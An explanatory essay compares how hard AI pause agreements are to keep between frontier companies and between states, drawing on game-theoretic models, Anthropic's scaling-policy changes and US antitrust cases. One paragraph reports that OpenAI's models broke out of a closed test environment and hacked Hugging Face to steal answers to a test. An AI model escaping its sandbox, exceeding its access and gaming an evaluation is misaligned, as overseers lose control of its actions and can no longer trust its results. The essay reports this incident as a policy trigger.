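# Pause Agreements Between AI Companies and Between States: Which Are Harder to Keep

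## What a pause agreement asks of companies and of states

In a pause agreement, rivals promise to slow or stop building more capable AI on the understanding that the others will do the same. The rivals may be frontier AI companies, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The rivals may also be states, above all the United States and China, whose governments would then have to make the companies in their countries comply. As of December 2026, neither kind of agreement exists. Both would be hard to keep for the same reason, which is that a party that keeps working while the others wait may gain an advantage. But companies and states differ in how much they would gain by doing so and in what could stop them.

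Restraint is any deliberate limit on work that makes AI more capable. Pacing slows the work and a pause stops it for a time, and people who want one often object when it is called the other. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote as Anthropic's chief executive that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He meant that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and outsiders should confirm it. Most proposals in 2026 were for pacing in this sense. Pacing is probably harder to check than a pause, because an inspector can see whether a training run is switched off but would need an agreed measure of progress to tell whether it is going too fast.

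Most of these proposals stem from a worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a large and growing share of the work of building their successors. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that each generation could then build the next faster than people could on their own. This matters for agreements as well as for safety, because if being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead, a few months of secret work could be worth far more than before.

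Defection means breaking an agreed restraint, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage over those who keep it. Verification is whatever the parties use to check on one another.

### Acting alone, agreeing, and obeying a common rule

A company that slows down by itself has no agreement for others to break, and it can change its mind at any time. OpenAI did this when it paused its own model training after a security breach in July 2026, and Anthropic did it in November. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. It is also delaying pretraining (the long first phase of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. The weakness of such steps is that rivals need not follow. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *We Must Pace the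 Frontier*, argues against Anthropic's plan by quoting the company's own earlier remark that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else.

Each party to a pause agreement holds back because the others do, so the agreement needs terms. Anthropic, quoted in Lawfare, lists these as "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A party can defect from the agreement only once such terms exist.

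A statute can impose a common rule on every competitor in a country at once, including those that never consented. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes American legislation that would, among other things, make every frontier company wait before using a new model to improve the next one. Parekh puts that wait at 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted on its own. So the company would accept a delay four to six times as long if its competitors had to observe it too. The difference is a rough measure of the competitive disadvantage of acting alone, since Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment and may lengthen them. The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the inadequacy of the offer left him almost speechless.

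A national law solves the problem of holding a country's companies to a pause, but the same problem then arises between states. China would see an American law that slows every American company as unilateral restraint, which it could match or exploit. Amodei accepted this in September, when he wrote that pacing within democracies is "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes", because a longer delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead.

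### When a party will keep its word

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* puts the companies' position in terms of a standard puzzle from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma both parties do better if both hold back than if neither does, yet each does better still by pressing on, whatever the other chooses. If nothing else changes, both press on. An agreement has to change what follows from pressing on, and it holds for a given party only if

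gain from defecting < chance of detection in time × loss if detected.

The loss covers all the harm a party would suffer if its breach were detected, including any part of the gain it would have to give up. "In time" matters because the others may discover a breach only after the new model is in use, when they may be unable to catch up.

Suppose several companies have agreed to a pause, and one of them could earn an extra $10 billion from a secret three-month training run but would lose $20 billion in fines and cancelled contracts if caught. (These figures are made up.) If the others have a 40% chance of finding out in time, the expected loss is $8 billion and cheating is profitable, but at 60% the expected loss rises to $12 billion and it is not. The company breaks even at 50%, which is the gain divided by the loss. If the gain were $25 billion and the loss stayed the same, even certain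 detection would not deter the company, and more inspectors would be a waste of money. Only a heavier penalty or a smaller gain would help.

Real parties do not know these numbers, and what a party gains by cheating depends on what it expects of the others. A government that suspects its rival is already cheating expects to fall behind if it complies, so it has more to gain by cheating too. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic made this point in a June 2026 statement. According to DigiconAsia's summary, they said that even well-meant restraint between the United States and China could break down if one side feared falling behind. But a party that believes uncontrolled AI would harm everyone, itself included, has less to gain from racing towards it.

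Five questions follow, and they can be put to companies and to states alike.

1. How large is the gain? For a company it comes mostly as revenue and market position, for a state as security and power, and in both cases it turns on how long a lead lasts.
2. Who can see a breach? The answer sets the chance of detection, and "in time" is the demanding part of it.
3. Who can punish one? Companies live under courts and regulators that can compel them. The United States and China have no such authority above them.
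4. How many parties must agree? If each has a 95% chance of keeping its word, and their choices are independent, two parties both hold about 90% of the time and six all hold about 74% of the time. In practice the choices are linked, since one breach invites the next. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with.
5. What leaks out anyway? Capability can spread without anyone breaking a promise. Researchers change employers, and firms outside the agreement carry on. Axios points to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as already beyond the control of any one company or government.

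### From the 2023 letter to the summer of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No company paused. The commercial mood that month seems to have favored speed, judging by a leaked recording that Fortune (2023) described, in which Microsoft executives told the company's AI ethics staff that top management wanted OpenAI's technology in its products as fast as possible. The letter specified no inspector or penalty, so a company that ignored it risked only some criticism.

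Amodei gives another reason that pause was a poor idea. He writes that it was unclear in 2023 what anyone would do with the extra time, because models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. He compares studying their risks then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two would now bring real gains in safety. This argument is about the value of a pause, not about whether companies would have kept one in 2023 or would keep one now.

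Two events in the summer of 2026 shifted discussion of a pause from advocacy to planning. On June 4, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Favaro and Clark argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026), and that a meaningful pause would need several laboratories in different countries to follow common rules. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

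A week later, employees of the frontier companies published a statement titled Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one later, supported by a third party. The signers' stated reason was that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down by itself.

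The copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic's staff supplied 533, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. By August 2 the total was 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The signers were a small minority of staff at these companies. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces one estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, of 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. But they included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. SpaceXAI was conspicuously absent.

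The statement's value depends on how one reads its caution. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, complained that it played down the danger. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate and right, because it let people who disagreed about the risks sign. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, tests the reasoning behind the statement. It finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but much less understanding of how far this would speed up capabilities or what risks it would bring. It still favours preparing, including by having Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to get verification measures ready.

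### Amodei's three steps and his rivals' replies

Amodei's essay of September 12 set out a three-step plan under which each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei regards this access as the key to verifying any promise about pace, and Anthropic committed to it at once, without waiting for other companies.

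Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He conceded that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.

The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's, and he ranked the possible deals by difficulty. He thought a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. A shared duty to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argued, in effect, that a state would gain little by breaking the speed limit, because slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, much as Cold War caps on missiles left each side its deterrent. That is plausible if a small lead stays small, but if self-improvement compounds, the faster speed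 could give a state a large enough lead to make cheating worthwhile.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei's rivals answered his call to slow down within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company had been missing from the July statement, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details still had to be worked through. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went furthest. He agreed on the need to pace the frontier and committed to admitting independent evaluators with employee-like access, promising that "we will do the same". *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reprints his post. None of the posts named a rate of progress, a starting date or a penalty, so there was still no agreement for a company to break.

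David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to bend regulation to its own advantage. Altman said that OpenAI needed neither legislation nor an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both men were talking about what a company can do alone. A joint limit is legally different because competition law may forbid rivals to agree on when they bring products to market. Within a week of the essay, chatbot subscribers had sued four of the companies, alleging such an agreement.

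### Who should set the pace

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to company heads designing the limits at all. He argues that every one of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revise any of them once it gets in the way. He most strongly criticizes the proposal for embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and enforces this with heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay an evaluator at Anthropic, where he keeps seeing entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000. If evaluators earned a fifth of that, he argues, they would soon apply for jobs at the company they were inspecting. If the same funders paid them equally, they would come to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron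 before the energy company collapsed.

This is a strong objection to voluntary inspection, because a company that can dismiss an evaluator can remove the added chance of detection whenever it likes. The objection is weaker against inspection required by law. In his November essay, Amodei asked for legislation requiring embedded evaluators. The White House Accord, a voluntary pact between the government and leading AI companies, had already recommended similar steps. He also wanted states to stay free to pass stricter laws and no company to escape liability merely by complying, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

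Karpf's wider complaint, that the industry should not shape its own regulation, still applies after that change, and some people inside the industry share the concern. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, wrote that democratic processes, not individual laboratories, should decide the pace of progress. Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic on different grounds. He argues that by competing at the frontier to set a good example, it draws its rivals into the race as well as into better habits. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

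Karpf believes Amodei's fear is sincere but comes second to the business, writing that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". At the time of the September essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion.

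## What a company and a state each gain by breaking a pause

The $30 trillion market that Anthropic described to investors is an obvious reason for a company to break a pause. More generally, a company or a state may cheat because it wants the rewards of being first, or because it fears what will happen if a rival gets there first. The danger created by its extra speed should deter it, but it bears only part of that danger. The rewards, the fear and the danger can each change independently. If inspectors confirmed that rivals' data centres were idle, a party racing only out of fear would stop, but one that wanted the rewards would see a chance to get ahead.

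A company that breaks a pause mostly stands to gain profit. It also fears losing customers, investors and researchers to whoever has the best model, and at worst going out of business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds both motives in the October prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. In his reading, recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, a pause on recursive self-improvement would suspend the plan that Anthropic is presenting to investors.

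A state would break a pause to gain a military advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says most calls to race rest on the belief that the first state to control AI that matches the best people in every field would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate all the others. States also fear being dominated themselves. The owners of a beaten company can sell it or invest elsewhere, but a state that loses its sovereignty has no similar option.

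A catastrophe would destroy a company's value, but most of the harm would fall on people who own no part of the company. A government has reason to count the harm to all its citizens, though not to its rival's. The danger should restrain a state more than a company, but a state probably also has more to gain from breaking a pause and more to fear from a rival breaking it first.

### Three companies in a race

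The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts these motives into a model of three competing companies. It covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. It puts 5% into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Faster research gets a company to the end sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up, which in Gan's main case raises the risk of catastrophe. Each company's payoff is

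chance that no company causes a catastrophe × discount for delay × (base value + prize × chance of winning it).

In Gan's model, a catastrophe at one company wipes out all three. Otherwise, each company keeps its base value and one also wins a prize worth three times that value, so a loser ends up with a quarter of what the winner has. If losing meant bankruptcy, the temptation to break the pause would be stronger than in the model. A company one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if it had no lead.

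Gan then works out how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. When all the companies have to slow down together, nobody loses ground and the only cost is waiting a month longer for the money, which Gan sets at 0.25%. A cut of 0.25% in the total hazard is then enough. A company that races has a much higher hurdle:

number of companies × monthly discount rate + contest sensitivity × number of rivals × prize's share of the industry's value.

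The hurdle rises with the number of companies because a catastrophe would destroy all three companies' stakes, while each company counts only its own. It also depends on the prize, which is half of the industry's value, and on contest sensitivity, which is how much a month's lead improves a company's odds against a rival. Gan sets contest sensitivity at about 7.5%. The hurdle is therefore 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the 0.25% hurdle under a common rule.

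At that hurdle, the three companies spend half their compute on capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. The common rule that would be best for them jointly is nearly a pause, leaving only 0.06% of compute for capability research. Under that rule, they would finish in 69 months with a 6% risk. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, they would finish in 30 months with a 47% risk.

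How much of the added risk comes from the contest depends on whether another cause is removed first. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if each company first had to count all the danger its own research adds, the risk would already be down to 33%, and removing the contest would close only the remaining 39% of the gap. The two answers average 65%. They differ because the effects of the contest and of ignoring danger multiply. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will accept three times as much of it for the same gain.

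These calibrations are assumed. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the contest sensitivity so that the companies would spend half their compute on research. The model therefore shows how strong competition for a prize would have to be if companies raced this fast despite this much danger, but it is not evidence that such competition drives real companies. With a full-speed risk of 25%, the contest's average share drops to 44%. Below a risk of about 12%, impatience and disregard for the others' losses would be enough to explain the race without the contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risks of 5% to 10%, although the surveys did not ask them to assume a full-speed takeoff.

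In Gan's model, each company races harder as more join, because it has more rivals to take the prize from. Two companies would put 11% of their compute into research and run a 53% risk. Four would put in 95%, the most the model allows, and run an 81% risk. Gan assumes here that the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of companies. If each newcomer instead adds its own danger, individual companies may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five companies.

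When one of the three companies cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow down only partly, from 50% to 35%. They slow down because each is now more likely to win, so extra speed gains it a little less. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. With a smaller prize, a slight slowdown by one company would even make the others speed up. An unenforced joint promise would not hold either, because once all three had slowed down, each could gain by speeding up again.

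Requiring more safety research does not remove the temptation either. If every company had to put 25% of its compute into safety research, all three would put the other 75% into capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord would not slow the race, because it provides for audits but sets no limit on speed. Publishing every finding immediately would slow it, because nobody could then get ahead, but foreign rivals could read the findings too.

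### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

The closest thing to a test of this model is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause unilaterally. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied the company's safety measures to the capabilities of its models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from February 24, dropped this requirement. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME, in a remark repeated by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors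 are blazing ahead".

This is almost exactly the reasoning in Gan's model. Anthropic still recommended strong safeguards for the whole industry but would not promise to follow all of them alone. It also kept two conditional promises to delay. If it has a highly capable AI model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all the competitors at that level can make such a case, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. In both situations Anthropic would lose little ground by delaying, and the companies in Gan's model are also most willing to delay when they would lose little ground.

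The stated motive was fear of losing to less careful rivals and, as a result, losing the ability to do safety research. But a company that simply wanted to get ahead would have made the same change, so readers cannot tell from the explanation which motive mattered more.

Competition was not the only reason for the change, which weakens the case as evidence. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also blamed tests too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a political climate hostile to regulation. It added that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. It cited a RAND report which found that the highest level of security against theft by states was "currently not possible", a problem that a company without competitors would also have faced.

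The old promise was also less firm than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote, broadened in the policy's second version, that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. In their account, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could relax them if its rivals had weaker ones, whereas it now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they came to prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post about the change, were still arguing over whether the earlier commitments had ever meant that Anthropic would pause alone.

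Anthropic gave up its promise to pause before it had reached the point of having to pause. Even that may make other companies more tempted to break their own commitments. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some critics now regard all the laboratories' safety commitments as worthless, and a company that expects its rivals to break their commitments has more to fear from keeping its own.

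Later versions of the policy softened the change slightly. Since April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in November that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, judging by the models it expects to build rather than those it has. Meeting the threshold obliges Anthropic to delay only if it also has a clear lead, or has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make a good case that they have contained the risk. Anthropic did adopt some delays alone that month, which shows that a company will give up some speed without its rivals, but those delays amount to a few weeks, while the common rule in Gan's model adds more than four years.

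### Two states and a shrinking window

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks whether two countries could keep to a pause that they had already agreed on. One leads and the other is six months behind. Both stop capability research for 36 months and carry on with safety research, but either could secretly start again. A country's payoff is

chance of avoiding catastrophe × (value of survival + share of control × value of control) − costs.

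Gan sets the value of survival at 1 and the value of control at 4, in arbitrary units. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. After subtracting the costs, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both advance. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and its rival gets 0.6. A country therefore gains 0.7 by cheating on a rival that keeps the pause. A country that advances because it fears its rival will do the same gains 0.4 if it is right, since it gets 1.0 instead of 0.6.

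If inspectors catch a cheating state in time, its rival ends its own pause and both get the open-race payoff of 1.0. A state that complies gets 2.5, so a cheat risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7, and a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter it. At that detection rate, a state that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

A state has to detect cheating while it can still respond, and growing compute shortens the time it has. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Neither country's models improve during the pause, but their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 has 16 times as much compute as at the start, and the leader's model is no further ahead. Gan assumes that research speed rises only with the square root of compute, so the follower's own research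 goes four times as fast. Copying from the leader, which initially provides 81% of the follower's progress, does not speed up. Catching up then takes 8.6 months if the follower starts after one year of the pause and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

Catching a cheat sooner takes more intensive monitoring, which both countries must pay for. Neither will pay more than 1.5, which is how much better off it is pausing together than racing. At Gan's assumed price for monitoring, deterring a breakout is worth paying for only if the countries have at least 6.9 months to catch it. The time they have falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for them.

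| Change to Gan's assumptions | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader would win 55% of control in an open race, not 50% | 10.8 |
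| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both countries, which lets them pay for more monitoring. It also makes cheating less attractive by comparison. Without matched safety research, halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement supportable until month 31.8, after which less time remains in the 36-month pause than a cheating country would need to catch up. "Supportable" means only that the countries could keep the agreement. They could also both race at any point, and nothing in the model makes them choose the better outcome.

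Near-equal rivals are harder to hold to a pause because each has less time to respond if the other cheats. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the countries would pay for unless monitoring became cheaper. If the two are also equal in capability, a country that cheats is ahead from the first day, so the agreement can work only if a small lead is not enough to win. The agreement lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed work to build, and it cannot begin if it takes only six.

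Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also invented. In the model, the follower wins simply by passing the leader's frozen system. But in Gan's simulation, the leader finishes the takeoff period first even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months. Cheating therefore benefits a country only if it can make valuable use of a temporary lead, for example militarily.

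Comparing the two models cannot settle whether companies or states are harder to hold to a pause. The companies' 18 months is how long a race lasts, and the states' 18.9 months is how far into a pause an agreement can survive, so the similarity between the numbers is meaningless. The company model has no inspectors and no way to punish a breach. The state model has both, and companies might do just as well if Gan added them to the company model. In both models, a promise alone fails. The comparison can show which factors to target. Companies are more tempted to break a pause when they have more rivals and a lead is worth more, while an agreement between states depends on how long they have to respond and how much it costs to monitor each other.

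### Whether a state gains anything by racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a state's own interests, even if it wins. They start with a prisoner's dilemma and then change two of its payoffs. In the original game, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

The revised payoff when both sides race is 1 rather than 2, because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. These include an AI takeover, misuse, a preventive war by the losing side, a cascade of social breakdowns and a gradual surrender of power to AI systems. Making AI do what its developers intend would directly prevent only the takeover. Racing also wastes much of the safety research meant to make it tolerable, because a state that cannot stop has little use for a test that reveals danger.

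The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring dominance. A state might need a large lead to dominate, and its rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres before it gained one. Very fast AI self-improvement could produce such a lead, but would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result.

They say that with these numbers, racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant. If the rival holds back, a state does equally well by racing or holding back (3 against 3), and if the rival races, it does better by racing (1 against 0). They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, but they add that human extinction might be worse than a rival's victory, which could make holding back the better choice in that case.

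Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a state provokes its rival by racing. They point out that in 2025 governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries, so a race was not inevitable, and a state that acted as if it were might start one. If their payoffs are taken literally, a state gains by holding back only if doing so cuts the chance of its rival racing by more than a third. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, but the argument still requires that holding back make the rival less likely to race.

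If they are right that a country gains no more by cheating than by cooperating, no monitoring is needed to deter it, and the timing in Gan's model hardly matters. But the danger they emphasize also weakens the threat to resume racing if a rival cheats. When Gan replaces the game's mild risks with those of the takeoff scenario, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, so no amount of monitoring can deter the rival. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement works from then until month 10.4. If a full-speed race carries a 25% risk instead, the threat is believable from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so much less that the countries stop paying for monitoring almost at once.

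Governments will act on what they believe they would gain by developing advanced AI first, whether or not they are right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop it first, and that the American government's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

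## When competition law forbids companies to agree on a pause

Anthropic and OpenAI might violate American antitrust law just by signing a pause agreement, whereas the United States and China could sign the same agreement without breaking any competition law. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026), a lawyer at the Center for Law & AI Risk, writes that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure open to the industry, but that it is also the kind of cooperation most likely to cause antitrust trouble.

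### Agreements, output and the two tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would ban most ordinary business contracts, so judges apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They decide whether the companies made an agreement and, if so, which of two tests to judge it by.

An agreement can be unwritten. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a Justice Department manual under which any "understanding or meeting of the minds" between two competitors is enough. In a criminal case the agreement itself is the offence, so prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone acted on it. But companies that merely behave alike have not agreed. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that regional telephone companies had conspired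 to stay out of one another's territories, because the plaintiffs had described only parallel behaviour, which each company could have chosen for its own reasons.

If there was an agreement, a court usually applies the rule of reason, weighing the agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, are illegal per se, and courts condemn them without hearing the reasons for them.

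Felstead defines an output restriction as an agreement among competitors to limit the production, development or availability of a product. A joint pause on training and releasing models fits that definition closely. An ordinary cartel's customers get less of the product and pay more for it, whereas customers during a pause could use existing models as much as before and would only wait longer for better ones. A court might decide that slower improvement is not lower output, but a company would take a large risk by relying on that.

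The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share civil enforcement of antitrust law, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses. Even if an administration supported a pause and declined to sue, others still could.

### What the football and engineering cases decided

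Felstead's main authority on output is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *NCAA v. Board of Regents of Univ. of Okla.* The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs American college sports, had capped the number of football games that colleges could televise. When some colleges negotiated their own contract with NBC, the association threatened to discipline any that went through with it. The justices wrote that price-fixing and limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se. They applied the rule of reason instead because rival teams cannot produce a football season unless they agree on some rules, but the association still lost.

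AI companies would struggle to use the same exception. They already build and sell models without a joint pause, so they do not need one to have a product. They could argue that unrestrained competition will end in a catastrophe that destroys the market. But in the football case, the appeals court dismissed an argument that "competition will destroy the market" as contrary to the whole policy of the Sherman Act.

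Felstead's 2025 paper suggests that a pause might also escape the per se rule, because judges may hesitate to apply it when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. The paper cites the football case, but the justices said their decision there was not based on inexperience. In a footnote they acknowledged that inexperience is a reason for caution, but added that limits on output are usually harmful enough to condemn without studying the industry. The novelty of an AI pause therefore probably helps less than the paper implies. The justices also wrote in another footnote that good motives do not make an anticompetitive practice lawful.

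A pause agreement judged under the rule of reason could still be illegal, because safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the government sued over the society's code of ethics, which prohibited competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lower the quality of engineers' work and endanger the public. The U.S. Supreme Court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It refused to make an exception, even though engineers often work on large projects that affect public safety.

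Under this reasoning, judges consider only how an agreement affects competition, so they would not weigh lives saved against a loss of competition. The ruling left room for ethical rules that regulate and promote competition. AI companies might therefore be able to defend an agreement to publish the results of the same safety tests, which would help customers compare their models. An agreement to stop training would be much harder to defend on those grounds. The ruling dates from the 1970s, but in *NCAA v. Alston* the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) again described the Sherman Act as a policy of competition, based on the theory that market forces allocate resources best.

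### Four ways to arrange a pause

The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out the most detailed scheme. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models and publishes no related research. Other companies learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. Researchers then study the danger and add safeguards, and work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

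| Version | What a company commits to | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press it to pause | Little, since there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with its rivals to have its models tested, report failures and pause | Considerable, since a court could find it illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that all the companies use, to pause when any company's model fails | Easier to defend, but still resembles a joint limit on output |
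| Legal requirement | Obeying a law or regulation | None |

With a mutual auditor, no company signs anything with a competitor. But if Google's model failed the auditor's tests, OpenAI would have to stop work on similar models, so each company's output would still depend on its competitors' test results. Felstead thinks the companies could make a respectable argument that the rule of reason should apply if the auditor were independent and the tests left it no discretion.

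The last version carries no risk because companies that obey a statute have not conspired. Two governments could therefore agree on a pause and each impose it on its own companies by law, without any company making a deal with a rival.

Felstead finds that the features that make a pause work also expose the companies to a lawsuit. He lists commitment, a duty to notify the others, verification and consequences for defecting. These features discourage cheating, but they are also good evidence that an agreement exists and of its terms. In the football case, the trial judge treated the association's means of punishing colleges that strayed from their quotas as one of the marks of a "classic cartel". A company that wanted to be legally safe would choose a pause without inspectors or penalties, but its rivals would have little reason to keep it.

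But the conflict is only partial. Companies that announced a pause openly would not be hiding their agreement, so proof of it would do them little harm. They would have to argue that the agreement was reasonable. An independent auditor and published thresholds could help them show that the pause goes no further than the danger requires, though penalties would be harder to defend.

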